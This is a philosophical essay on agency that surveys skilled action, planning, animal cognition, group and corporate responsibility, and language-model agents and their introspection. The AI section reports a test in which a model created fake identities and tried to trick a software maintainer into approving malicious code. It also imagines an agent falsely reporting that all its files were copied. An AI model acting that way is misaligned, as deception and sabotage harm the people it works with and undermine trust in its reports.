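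Thinking about a skill can also spoil it. In 2002 Sian Beilock and colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while listening for a particular tone, and to putt while paying attention to their own swing. The golfers putted better when listening for the tone.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, replied in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing and perform better as a result. In her view, experiments like the one with the golfers make people attend to things they normally would not. Even the butcher Ding in the *Zhuangzi*, whom readers admire for cutting up an ox without deliberation, says he slows down and looks carefully at difficult joints.

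Marcus accepts that we rarely deliberate. He argues that a person can reach the same judgement with or without deliberation, just as someone who says at once that the butler must be guilty makes the same claim as someone who worked it out. On his view, reflection and ordinary action exercise the same capacities, so we are rational beings even when we are not reflecting. Dave Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, similarly criticises research on skilled engagement with the environment for tending to treat reasoning as something separate that is added to that engagement.

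This reply works well for Kaplan. His moves answered his opponent's threats, and he could presumably have explained many of them after the game. It works less well for slips of habit. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James mentioned absent-minded people who go upstairs to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. Each step leads smoothly to the next, but the sequence no longer serves their purpose. An additive theorist can easily explain this as habit continuing without reflection. A transformative theorist can say that the capacity misfired, and that the person would get up again as soon as they noticed. That may be true, but it makes reason sound much like a separate capacity that was inactive during the habit and corrected it afterwards, which is close to the additive account.

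### Lives in segments

Frankfurt, Velleman, Bratman and Korsgaard all describe agents whose motives, judgements and actions form a more or less consistent whole. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, argues that this describes human beings poorly. He calls people "serial hyperspecializers", meaning they adapt very closely to one social role and then, often without warning, have to adapt to another. Each role has its own standards for what counts as a good reason.

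He tests Bratman's theory with the example of a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making big decisions, and to keep politics out of his career. He then loses his post, and his supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve. If he follows his policies, he will probably stay and die. If he drops them and flees, he is clearly thinking for himself, but he is no longer acting on the policies that, on Bratman's account, speak for him.

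On Bratman's view, people can revise one policy in light of others. Millgram agrees that this often happens, but the professor has no policy that would lead him to change course in these conditions. A general policy of stopping to think in emergencies would not help, because he may not recognise an emergency. A policy covering every circumstance would be foolish, since nobody can think through circumstances they cannot foresee.

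Bratman can reply that he never claimed his model of self-government was the only one. This protects his theory from refutation, but it leaves the professor's decision unexplained. Ferrero can give a better answer. The professor must notice that his old standards have stopped making sense, weigh evidence he used to dismiss and act on what he concludes. He can still reflect critically even though his policies have failed him, so reflection and planning can occur separately, and reflection looks like the more important of the two.

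Responsibility also requires some unity across the segments. If the professor borrowed money from a neighbour before he fled, he still owes it in his new country, whatever has happened to his policies. To be responsible for the debt, he needs to be the same person who borrowed the money and be able to recognise that he owes it, which is much less unity than Bratman describes.

In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram goes further and argues that philosophers should not try to describe an ideal agent. He takes agency to be the ability to stay on course despite disturbances, and he thinks every way of achieving this works in some environments and fails in others. A planner does well in a stable society but badly in a failed state. A social climber with a single goal has nothing left to pursue when a revolution abolishes the aristocracy. Someone who does more of whatever goes well could adapt to both situations,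 but heroin could trap her, because it acts directly on the signal she uses to judge what is going well.

A defender of the ideal could propose an agent that changes its structure to suit each environment. Millgram replies that people can do this only up to a point, since nobody can acquire every skill on demand. Such an agent could still be an ideal that people fall short of, but it would be an ideal of coping with circumstances, and we could not use it to determine how much planning, consistency or self-knowledge a good agent needs.

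### The cases compared

The table compares five cases against the criteria they test. The entries for the chess player, the addict and the child are inferences from the descriptions above.

| Case | Plans | Knows what she or he is doing, and why | Responds to reasons | Own judgement supports the action | Reflects critically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck lies to protect Jim | Abandons his plan and improvises | Knows that he is lying for Jim, but not that this is right | Yes, on Arpaly's reading | No | Yes, but reaches the wrong conclusion |
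| Kaplan plays at speed | Has an aim and some strategy | Knows his move, and perhaps only part of the reason | Yes, to the position on the board | Yes | Could, but has little time |
| The professor flees | Has dropped his old policies | Yes | Yes | Yes, though his old policies do not | Yes, more than ever before |
| The unwilling addict injects | Yes, to get the drug | Yes | To some, but not to those she thinks best | No | Yes |
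| The seven-year-old apologises | For a few days at most | Yes | Yes, to simple ones | Yes | Can state reasons, but has not questioned her ends |

The first four people have all the abilities in the table but differ in how those abilities work together in a single action. These cases count against theories on which every intentional action must express the agent's considered judgement. They count much less against Ferrero, who describes capacities that a person can have without using. The child is better evidence against him, because she lacks some of the capacities.

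Full-blooded agency therefore looks most like a cluster of features with a closely connected core: understanding reasons as reasons, answering for what one does and being able to owe duties. Long-term planning, a settled standpoint and the habit of questioning one's ends are less closely connected to the rest, and people can have them to very different degrees. If Marcus is right, practical knowledge also belongs in the core.

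The features come in degrees, but they don't form a single scale. The addict plans better than Huck and judges her own situation more accurately, while Huck responds better to the reason that matters most. Ferrero's list gives no way to tell which of them is closer to being a full agent.

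## Can animals and groups meet the criteria?

If people can have the features of full-blooded agency to different degrees, other beings might have only a few of them. A chimpanzee, for example, may prepare for tomorrow but be unable to defend what it does. A company can publish a defence of its conduct even if it has never felt shame. Something needs little to be an agent at all, so it helps to start there before asking which features chimpanzees and companies have.

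### A swimming bacterium

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for minimal agency:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings and does not depend on an observer to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is, at least some of the time, the active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

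A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles into a new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar. It meets the first condition because it builds and repairs its own membrane, and the second because it drives its own swimming. It meets the third because the sugar feeds the processes that keep it alive, and it will die if it keeps swimming the wrong way.

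Other cases fail one of the conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor follows no norm of hers. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the active one. An agent can be active, as the second condition requires, without supplying all the energy. Gravity pulls down both a diver and a man who slips off a cliff, but the diver used her muscles to put herself in the air.

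The bacterium does all this without representing a goal. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its built-in goal is simply to go on existing. Barandiaran and colleagues can therefore answer the worry that anything that settles back into equilibrium might count as purposeful. A pendulum comes to rest, but nothing goes wrong for it if someone keeps pushing it.

A bacterium is about as far from full-blooded agency as an agent can be. There is a reason why it swims towards sugar, but the bacterium cannot give that reason, as a biologist could.

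Animals with brains do much more, though philosophers disagree about how much. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, describes Ruth Millikan's view that many, and perhaps all, nonhuman animals have only "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which represent a fact and direct a response at once. A hen, for example, uses a single food call to tell her chicks that there is food and that they should come. An animal with only such representations would not have to combine a belief with a separate goal to work out what to do. It could respond to a distant event only when it perceived a sign of that event.

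### Saving a tool for later

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test for planning based on an Estonian tale. As *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* recounts it, a girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the test, an animal must likewise collect a tool in one place for use in another, with nothing in front of it to prompt the choice.

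Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported such an experiment in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They first taught bonobos and orangutans to use a plastic tube to get grapes out of an apparatus. In the test, an ape could see the apparatus but not reach it, and could take any of four objects, only one of which was the right tool. The ape then left the room for an hour while the experimenters cleared away whatever it had not taken. If it came back with the tool, it could get the grapes.

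Six apes had 16 trials each. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, they succeeded in seven on average, but one succeeded in 15 and another in two. Choosing among the objects at random would give four successes on average. The best bonobo and the best orangutan brought the right tool back about half the time after a night away.

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested western scrub-jays, which store food for later. Each bird spent some nights in a room where it got breakfast and others in a room where it did not. During training the birds had only powdered food, which they could not store. Then one evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole food items. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds stored an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment both rooms offered breakfast, but of different kinds, and the jays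 tended to store in each room the food they would not find there.

Because jays naturally store food, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) gave five ravens tasks that ravens do not perform in the wild. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it and to trade a bottle cap with a human for food. Later they had to pick the useful object from several useless ones, well before they could use it. According to NPR's *Ravens Surprise Scientists By Showing They Can Plan*, they succeeded with the stone 86 percent of the time after a 15-minute delay and 88 percent after 17 hours. They also tended to pass up a small treat for an object that would earn a better one later.

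### Planning or association?

Critics suspected that the animals had learned to value the right object because it had led to food. Daniel Povinelli told Science News that most of the apes did not bring the tube back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were learning an association.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this explanation by simulating the ape and raven experiments. His model relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. It keeps an estimate of how good it is to encounter each thing and updates the estimate after each step:

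*new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what came next − old value)*

It updates the value of each action in the same way. Lind gave the good food a value of 6 and the small treat a value of 2. Suppose a raven picks up a token, meets the human and trades the token for good food, and that neither the token nor the human has any value for it at first. (These figures leave out a small cost that Lind attached to each action.)

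1. After the first trade, meeting the human is worth a fifth of 6, or 1.2. The token is still worth nothing, because what came after it had no value yet.
2. On the second trade, the token gains a fifth of 1.2, or 0.24.
3. By the sixth trade the token is worth slightly more than 2, and so more than the small treat.
4. After 35 trades, the number the ravens had in training, it is worth almost 6.

The simulated raven now takes the token and ignores the treat, although it has never represented the future. Across 500 simulated subjects, the model reproduced the main patterns in both studies, including the ravens' higher scores. The ravens had more training than the apes and had already learned that the other objects were useless. The experimenters kept rewarding correct choices during the tests. When Lind removed conditioned reinforcement from the model, it no longer reproduced the results.

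Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out association by running a control in which an ape that brought back the right tool received a reward without using it. The apes seldom brought it, but they should have done better if they had simply linked carrying the tool with getting food. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this version, and that two of the four apes never attempted the task.

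Lind shows that association could have produced the results, but not that it did. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review of bird cognition, argues that association alone cannot explain everything birds do, since chicks can find their way round a barrier without prior experience. The scrub-jays are also harder for Lind to explain, because they had one evening to store food and had never been rewarded for storing it in the right room. But a jay might prefer to store food in a place it associates with hunger. The result also may not hold for other birds, since *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Canada jays failed a similar test.

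Even if the ravens did imagine the next day, they only had to choose a familiar means to a familiar end. After Ruth decided to go to Bologna, she filled in her plan over several months and turned down extra shifts because they conflicted with it. None of these experiments required an animal to do anything like that.

### Newer experiments

People can also prepare for two outcomes when they don't know which will happen. A standard test uses a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that food dropped into the top comes out of one of two openings. Four-year-olds cover both openings from the first trial, but two-year-olds rarely do.

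In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) gave 12 elephants in Thailand roughly 180 or more solo trials each. Only one, Nammei, regularly covered both openings, by curling her trunk. She first tried this after 205 trials, and from then on did it in 46 percent of her solo trials. The researchers think she probably learned it by trial and error. They also mention an unpublished study in which four of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings on their first attempt, so the test may not separate humans from apes as clearly as it once seemed to.

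AP (2026) reports an experiment on imagination with Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among humans. Researchers pretended to pour juice into two cups and then pretended to empty one. When they asked which he wanted, he pointed to the other cup 68 percent of the time. When offered real juice and pretend juice, he chose the real juice almost 80 percent of the time, so he was probably not confusing the two. The psychologist Michael Tomasello objected that following imaginary juice is easier than keeping up a pretence. This is a good reason to doubt that Kanzi was playing, but it matters less for planning, because Lind's model cannot do what an ape does when it keeps track of juice that isn't there. However, Kanzi was a single ape with an unusual upbringing, so the result may not hold for other apes.

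### Do animals know what they know?

Critical reflection requires people to think about their own states of mind. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton looked for a simple form of this in two rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and then waited. On most trials it could choose whether to take a memory test, which involved picking out the same picture from a set of four. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and skipping the test earned a less attractive pellet. On the remaining trials the monkey had to take the test.

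Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They made their choice before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have based it on how hard the test looked. When Hampton showed no picture at the start, they usually skipped the test. So something inside the monkeys, such as the strength of their memory, was guiding the decision.

Carruthers doubts that such monkeys need to think about their memories. A weak memory could make a monkey less inclined to take the test, much as a full stomach makes it less inclined to eat. Hampton's experiment shows that an animal can use information about its own state to decide what to do, but it doesn't settle whether the monkeys think about their memories.

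A newer study, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. The researchers gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda a clue that food was in one of two boxes, then a clue that it was in the other. The chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the second clue was weaker and tended to switch when it was stronger. According to SciTechDaily's *Psychologists Discover That Chimps Can Think Rationally, Like Humans* (2025), the researchers ruled out that the animals were just following the most recent clue. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that the chimpanzees also changed their minds when something undermined the reason for their belief, as a person might on learning that a rattle in a box came from a stone rather than food.

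Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represented and weighed the evidence within a reflective process. If they are right, the claim that only humans respond to reasons as reasons needs qualifying. But a chimpanzee could be sensitive to how well a clue supports a belief without the concept of support, and it could not tell another chimpanzee why it had switched its choice.

### Korsgaard's animals

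Korsgaard can accept most of these results and still deny that animals are rational. In *Self-Constitution*, she argues that an action has two parts, an incentive, which makes something seem worth pursuing or avoiding, and a principle, which determines what to do about it. When a cat sees a mouse, the mouse's movement is the incentive, and the cat's instinct supplies the principle that such things are for chasing. Instincts make up the cat's nature, so a chase that follows from them is the cat's own action and not just something that happens in it.

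Instinct, as Korsgaard uses the word, is not a fixed reflex, and a clever animal can learn that a new sound means food and find new ways to get it. She calls this ability intelligence, which concerns the world and how things in it are connected. Reason, in her sense, concerns whether the grounds on which one is about to act are good. The cat already has its principle, so it never asks whether the mouse's movement is a reason to pounce.

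On this view, the raven experiments test intelligence. A raven could plan for a week and still be unable to ask whether dog food was worth the effort. The chimpanzees are a harder case, because they seem to have assessed the grounds for a belief. Korsgaard could reply that they were still finding out where the food was, which is a step short of asking whether their hunger justified taking it from a smaller chimpanzee. This reply seems right, but it leaves a smaller difference between humans and apes than a contrast between reason and instinct suggests.

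### Rowlands and the elephant who helped

Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that some animals act for moral reasons although they can't examine those reasons. In one of his examples, an elephant named Eleanor collapsed in Kenya in 2003. Grace, an elephant from another family, used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet and tried to make her walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace stayed and kept trying to lift her.

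On Rowlands's account, Grace's concern can be a moral reason because it responds to something that matters morally, Eleanor's suffering. This response must be reliable rather than a lucky coincidence, but Grace does not need to think that suffering is bad. Rowlands calls an animal that can act on such a concern a moral subject, but he does not call Grace a moral agent because he reserves that term for beings responsible for what they do.

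Korsgaard and other Kantians would object that an animal cannot act for a moral reason if it has no control over what moves it, and that control requires reflection. Rowlands replies that reflection does not provide this control. If Grace's concern simply happens to her, a person's thoughts about their own concern may simply happen to them too, and it is mysterious why thinking about a concern should create control over it. Watson raises a similar question about higher-order desires. But people can sometimes change what they do because they see, on reflection, that their sympathy is misplaced. This may fall short of complete control, but Grace presumably cannot do it.

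Laboratory evidence for concern like Grace's has simpler explanations. In the 1960s Jules Masserman and colleagues found that most of their rhesus monkeys avoided pulling a chain that delivered food if it also gave another monkey an electric shock, and one went without food for 12 days. The monkeys may have cared about the victim, or they may have found its cries unpleasant. Rowlands needs the first explanation to be true, because someone who only wants to escape the noise could leave instead of helping.

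If Rowlands is right, Grace, like Huck Finn, responds to a moral reason without judging that it is one. But Huck can feel ashamed of breaking a promise and try to explain himself, even if he does it badly. Rowlands agrees that nobody should blame an elephant for walking past. So even on his view, animals lack the core of the cluster, which includes answering for what one does and being able to owe duties.

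### Three owners and an oven

Hope and colleagues also tested their elephants in pairs. The pairs got the food in 60 percent of trials, while one elephant covering one opening could expect to get it in only 50 percent. The pairs covered both openings in 35 percent of trials, and neither elephant had to realise that together they were doing so. A pair can do better than an individual without the pair itself having a plan or any views.

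Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some human groups have views of their own. They start from what Pettit called the discursive dilemma. Suppose Amina, Boris and Clare own a bakery and vote on whether to buy a new oven. All three agree that they should buy one if and only if the old oven is unsafe and they can afford a new one.

| | The old oven is unsafe | We can afford a new one | We should buy a new one |
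|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clare | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each owner's views are consistent, the majority views are inconsistent when combined. If the bakery adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the old oven is unsafe, that it can afford a new one and that it should not buy one. Together, these views contradict the rule that every owner accepts.

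In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments on questions connected in this way if it also meets three conditions. It must accept any consistent views the members may have, treat the members equally, and settle each question only by the members' views on that question, using the same method for every question.

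The owners can avoid this problem by giving up the last condition. They could vote only on the first two questions and derive the third answer from the results. The bakery would then buy the oven, although two of its three owners think it shouldn't. Or they could follow the majority and not buy the oven. To be consistent, the bakery would then have to reject one of the other two claims, even though each has majority support. In both cases, the bakery holds a view that most of its owners reject.

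The choice of procedure also gives the owners a reason to be dishonest. If they vote only on the first two questions, Boris can stop the purchase by pretending to think the old oven is safe.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that a group that deals with such conflicts and acts on the results can be an agent with judgments of its own. They think the members' views and the procedure together fix what the group thinks, so the group doesn't have a mind independent of its members. But the owners' views on buying the oven aren't enough to determine the bakery's view on buying it. If Boris and Clare had both thought the old oven safe, the vote on buying would still have been one to two, but under the first procedure the bakery would not have bought the new one.

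A sceptic can accept all of this and say that the bakery's "judgment" is only a position that three people have agreed to act on. Lawyers often argue from claims they do not believe, and nobody concludes that some other mind believes them. This seems the better account of three owners in one room. It is harder to apply to a large company, where thousands of people may act on a position they never agreed to, without knowing who did. A supplier can predict such a company's behaviour much more easily from its stated policy than from its employees' opinions. That is a good reason to treat the company as an agent for many purposes, though it does not show that anything besides people understands the policy.

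Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the usual conception of agency, based on intentions, cannot establish that a group is an autonomous agent. She thinks the tradition of Barandiaran and colleagues can, because its conditions for agency do not include being alive. A company replaces its staff and equipment, adjusts to its market and may collapse if it adjusts badly. If that is enough for agency, it makes the company only a minimal agent, like a bacterium.

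### Can a company plan and know what it is doing?

Planning is the feature that companies most clearly have. Suppose the bakery decides in January to open a second shop by September. It later looks for premises, hires a manager and turns down a catering contract that would use up the money for the shop. The decision works just as Bratman says intentions do, and it can remain in force after everyone who made it has left.

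Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's internal decision structure makes this possible. The structure is a chart of who may decide what, plus rules about what counts as a company decision. When Amina signs a lease with the others' approval, the rules make her act an act of the bakery, but they don't if the lease is for her own flat. French thought this was enough to make a company a moral person, a claim he later dropped.

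It is harder to say that a company knows what it is doing. The builder in the trench is guiding the work, so she knows she is building a house. But a company's directors may announce that they have withdrawn a product while a branch is still selling it. They resemble Anscombe's man who directs a project he can't see, and they know what the company is doing only as long as other people carry out their orders and report back.

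American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. In a 1987 case, the Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals that the law required it to report. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, and others knew the other parts, the bank knew them all. This may be a sensible way to stop companies from escaping liability because knowledge is divided among their employees, but it isn't practical knowledge, because facts that nobody has put together can't guide what anyone does.

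### Blaming the company

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and no one checked them. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, although other captains had asked the company for one. A public inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But the prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough to stand for the company was guilty of the crime.

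List and Pettit use cases like this to argue for holding groups responsible. They set three conditions: the group faces a morally significant choice, it can form judgments about what is at stake, and it has the control to choose between the options. The ferry company seems to meet them. It could have fitted the lights, its managers had heard why they were needed, and it had the money. If we blame only individuals, we may find that many people were slightly at fault but nobody was responsible for the outcome as a whole.

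One objection is that there may be no missing blame. Because the harm was enormous, people expect to find an equally enormous fault, but many minor faults can cause a disaster. Individual managers also dismissed the requests, and blaming the company may make it easier to forget them. A fine may also hurt shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong.

Strawson's account of blame raises a different difficulty. Someone who resents a wrong expects the wrongdoer to be able to feel guilt, but a company feels nothing. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied in 2017 that a company can have states that play the same role as guilt. It can recognise that it caused harm, pay compensation and change how it runs its ships, all because of what it did. This covers most of what the victims' families could reasonably demand, but perhaps not remorse, which only the people in the company could feel.

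A ferry company can therefore be answerable in a fairly full sense, since its board can give the company's reasons, hear objections and change the policy. It can do so only because the board members understand reasons. A company with nobody who could follow an argument could not answer one, whatever its decision structure. This dependence does not excuse the company, any more than a person's dependence on her brain excuses her. But unlike brain cells, managers can be to blame themselves, so an inquiry that blames the company still has to ask what each manager knew about the doors.

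## Can artificial systems plan and know what they are doing?

When a company carries out a plan, at least some of its staff understand it. Suppose the bakery's owners ask a language-model agent, instead of an employee, to move their website to a new hosting company. Such an agent runs a language model repeatedly, with tools and memory, to pursue a task. It compares prices, opens an account, copies the files and tests the new site while Amina, Boris and Clare are asleep, so if anything understands the plan during that time, it is the software.

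Whether the software has a plan depends partly on what having one involves. Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat his example of a chess program. We can predict the program's next move more easily by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing what happens in the circuits. They treat the stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the program is really like. Dennett often made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way really has beliefs and desires. By that standard the website agent has a plan, because Amina can best predict what it will do next by supposing that it means to get the new site running.

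Realists also want to find suitable states in the system. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) reports that List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List thinks people, groups and electronic hardware can all have such states.

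Researchers can test whether a system has states that represent how things are. In an experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that the model was using it. It is harder to find a state that represents how a system would like things to be, because a state can make an outcome more likely without representing it as a goal.

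On metabolic views, no present machine is even a minimal agent. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions for minimal agency to current language models and concluded that they are not agents. Engineers set a language model's boundaries, while a bacterium maintains its own, and if the bakery's website fails to load, nothing goes wrong for the model. This is a serious objection if agents must have something at stake. But it would apply however well the system planned, so it doesn't show whether the system can plan.

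### Software built on Bratman's theory

In 1988 Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for an artificial agent that has too little time to weigh every option. Their work helped to start a tradition of belief-desire-intention software. A hospital robot that carries blood samples could use it like this:

1. Its beliefs are a database of facts, such as which lifts are working, which it updates from its sensors.
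2. Its desires are the things it could try to achieve, such as delivering the samples or recharging its battery.
3. It picks a plan that suits its beliefs from a library that programmers wrote, and stores this plan as an intention.
4. It rules out jobs that conflict with the intention, and leaves details, such as the route on the fourth floor, until it gets there.
5. It drops the intention once it has delivered the samples or comes to believe that it can't.

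Programmers also have to decide how often the robot should reconsider its plans. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this in 1991 with simulated agents that earned points by filling holes that kept appearing and disappearing in a grid. "Bold" agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, did better when the grid changed slowly, while "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step, did better when it changed fast. The results support Bratman's early, pragmatic defence of stability, but also suggest that the right amount of stability depends on the environment.

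The robot follows Bratman's norms because programmers wrote them into it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed it understood something. Calling a stored plan an "intention" would be the same mistake if the name were the only evidence. But the robot's plan also blocks other jobs and gives the robot further problems to solve. If an intention is anything that has these effects, the robot has simple intentions. It still cannot make a plan that nobody put in the library, and it does not know why anyone wants the samples.

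### How a language-model agent works

A language model can draft a plan for almost anything, but no part of it is obviously an intention. It is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, that a computer uses to calculate which word or part of a word is likely to come next in a text. The bakery's agent puts this calculation in a loop:

1. A program gives the model a text containing the owners' instructions, a list of tools and any notes from earlier work.
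2. The model adds to the text. The addition may include a request to use a tool, for example to list the files on the old site.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model runs again on the longer text, until it produces a final answer or the program stops it.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, stress that the model itself is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next. If the agent chose a host at midnight, that choice guides it at three o'clock only because the choice is still in the text or the notes.

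Such agents can nevertheless finish long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The figure doesn't mean that the agent worked for 16 hours, or that it would succeed at most tasks of that length.

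### Bratman's norms, one by one

Long tasks provide better evidence of means-end coherence than of the other norms. An agent could hardly finish two days' worth of a programmer's work, even half the time, unless it usually took the steps its goal required. Such an agent can also work out steps that nobody gave it. Fourie cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In pursuing its goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. It seems to have been filling in a partial plan.

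The norm that intentions must be consistent with beliefs is harder to apply. Suppose 40 files fail to copy and the error message appears in the agent's text, but the agent then writes that it has copied everything and will close the old account. It may have a false belief about the files, or no settled belief about them. Perrier and Bennett point out that small changes in wording can produce very different outputs, and that the same question can get contradictory answers. If the agent's answer about the files changes with Amina's phrasing, it is hard to say which beliefs its intentions should fit.

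To see how agglomeration can fail, suppose the owners allow the agent €300. A year's hosting costs €180, a page design costs €90 and a set of photographs costs €80. The agent can afford any two of these, but all three cost €350. If one text contains all the prices, a capable model will probably notice that the total is over budget. But the agent may divide the work among three runs of the same model, each given the full budget and only one of the prices. Each run then makes an affordable purchase, and together they overspend. According to Perrier and Bennett, even in a single run, earlier instructions can lose influence as the text gets longer.

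The agent's statelessness matters most for stability. Suppose two hosts are equally good and the agent picks the first. The text then becomes too long, so the program replaces it with a summary that leaves out the choice. On the next run, the agent picks the second host. It no longer has a record of its first choice, so it hasn't reconsidered without good reason, as Ruth would have done if her friend's photographs had made her switch to Lisbon. But an agent that often loses its decisions doesn't get the benefits that Bratman thinks stable plans provide.

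Finishing a long task therefore doesn't show that an intention persisted throughout. An agent could reread its instructions before every step, do whatever then seemed most useful, and still finish. In Ferrero's terms, its activity would be continuous without being unified. A better test would give the agent two equally good hosts, wait until it had chosen one, and then delete the record of the choice in half of the runs. If the agent kept to its choice only in the runs where the record survived, the decision would depend on the record to persist.

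That result wouldn't rule out an intention, because people also rely on diaries. If the agent treats the recorded choice as settled, rejects incompatible options and works out the remaining steps, the record does much of what Bratman says an intention does. The bakery's agent may well have a plan in this sense for one night. Nothing in METR's results suggests that it has plans of its own for next year, or that it has to fit the website around anything else it cares about.

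### Can a model tell what is going on inside it?

A language model learned from many texts in which people describe their thinking, so it can produce fluent sentences about its own thinking whether or not they are true. Researchers therefore compare its reports with something they can check.

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the model's temperature setting, which controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. They counted the judgement as introspection in a "lightweight" sense if it was correct and the temperature had helped to cause it.

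Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. Someone can learn from a thermometer whether she has a fever, but that isn't introspection. They argue that introspection requires a process that gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation.

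One study tested four models at temperatures from 0 to 2, with prompts that asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence. The models judged their temperature from the sentence, as any reader could, and nearly always called it high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever it really was. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

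Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by changing a model's activations, which a reader of the text cannot see. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the activations of Claude models when a prompt asked about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted their average activations for other words. He used the difference to represent the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added this representation to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

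Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word for it and then identified it correctly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just two of 50 answers suggested introspection. He stresses that the models usually fail and may invent many of the details they report.

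Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate, depends causally on that state, and is not inferred from the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own, not just put it into words. For example, a model with an injected representation of bread may simply start talking about bread. Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought makes it less likely that a successful answer is only talk of this kind, but Lindsey admits that his evidence that models represent their states as their own is indirect.

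### Something unusual, but what?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether Lindsey's results meet that last requirement. In Lindsey's trials, only injections made the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original design but often classified these prompts as injections. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

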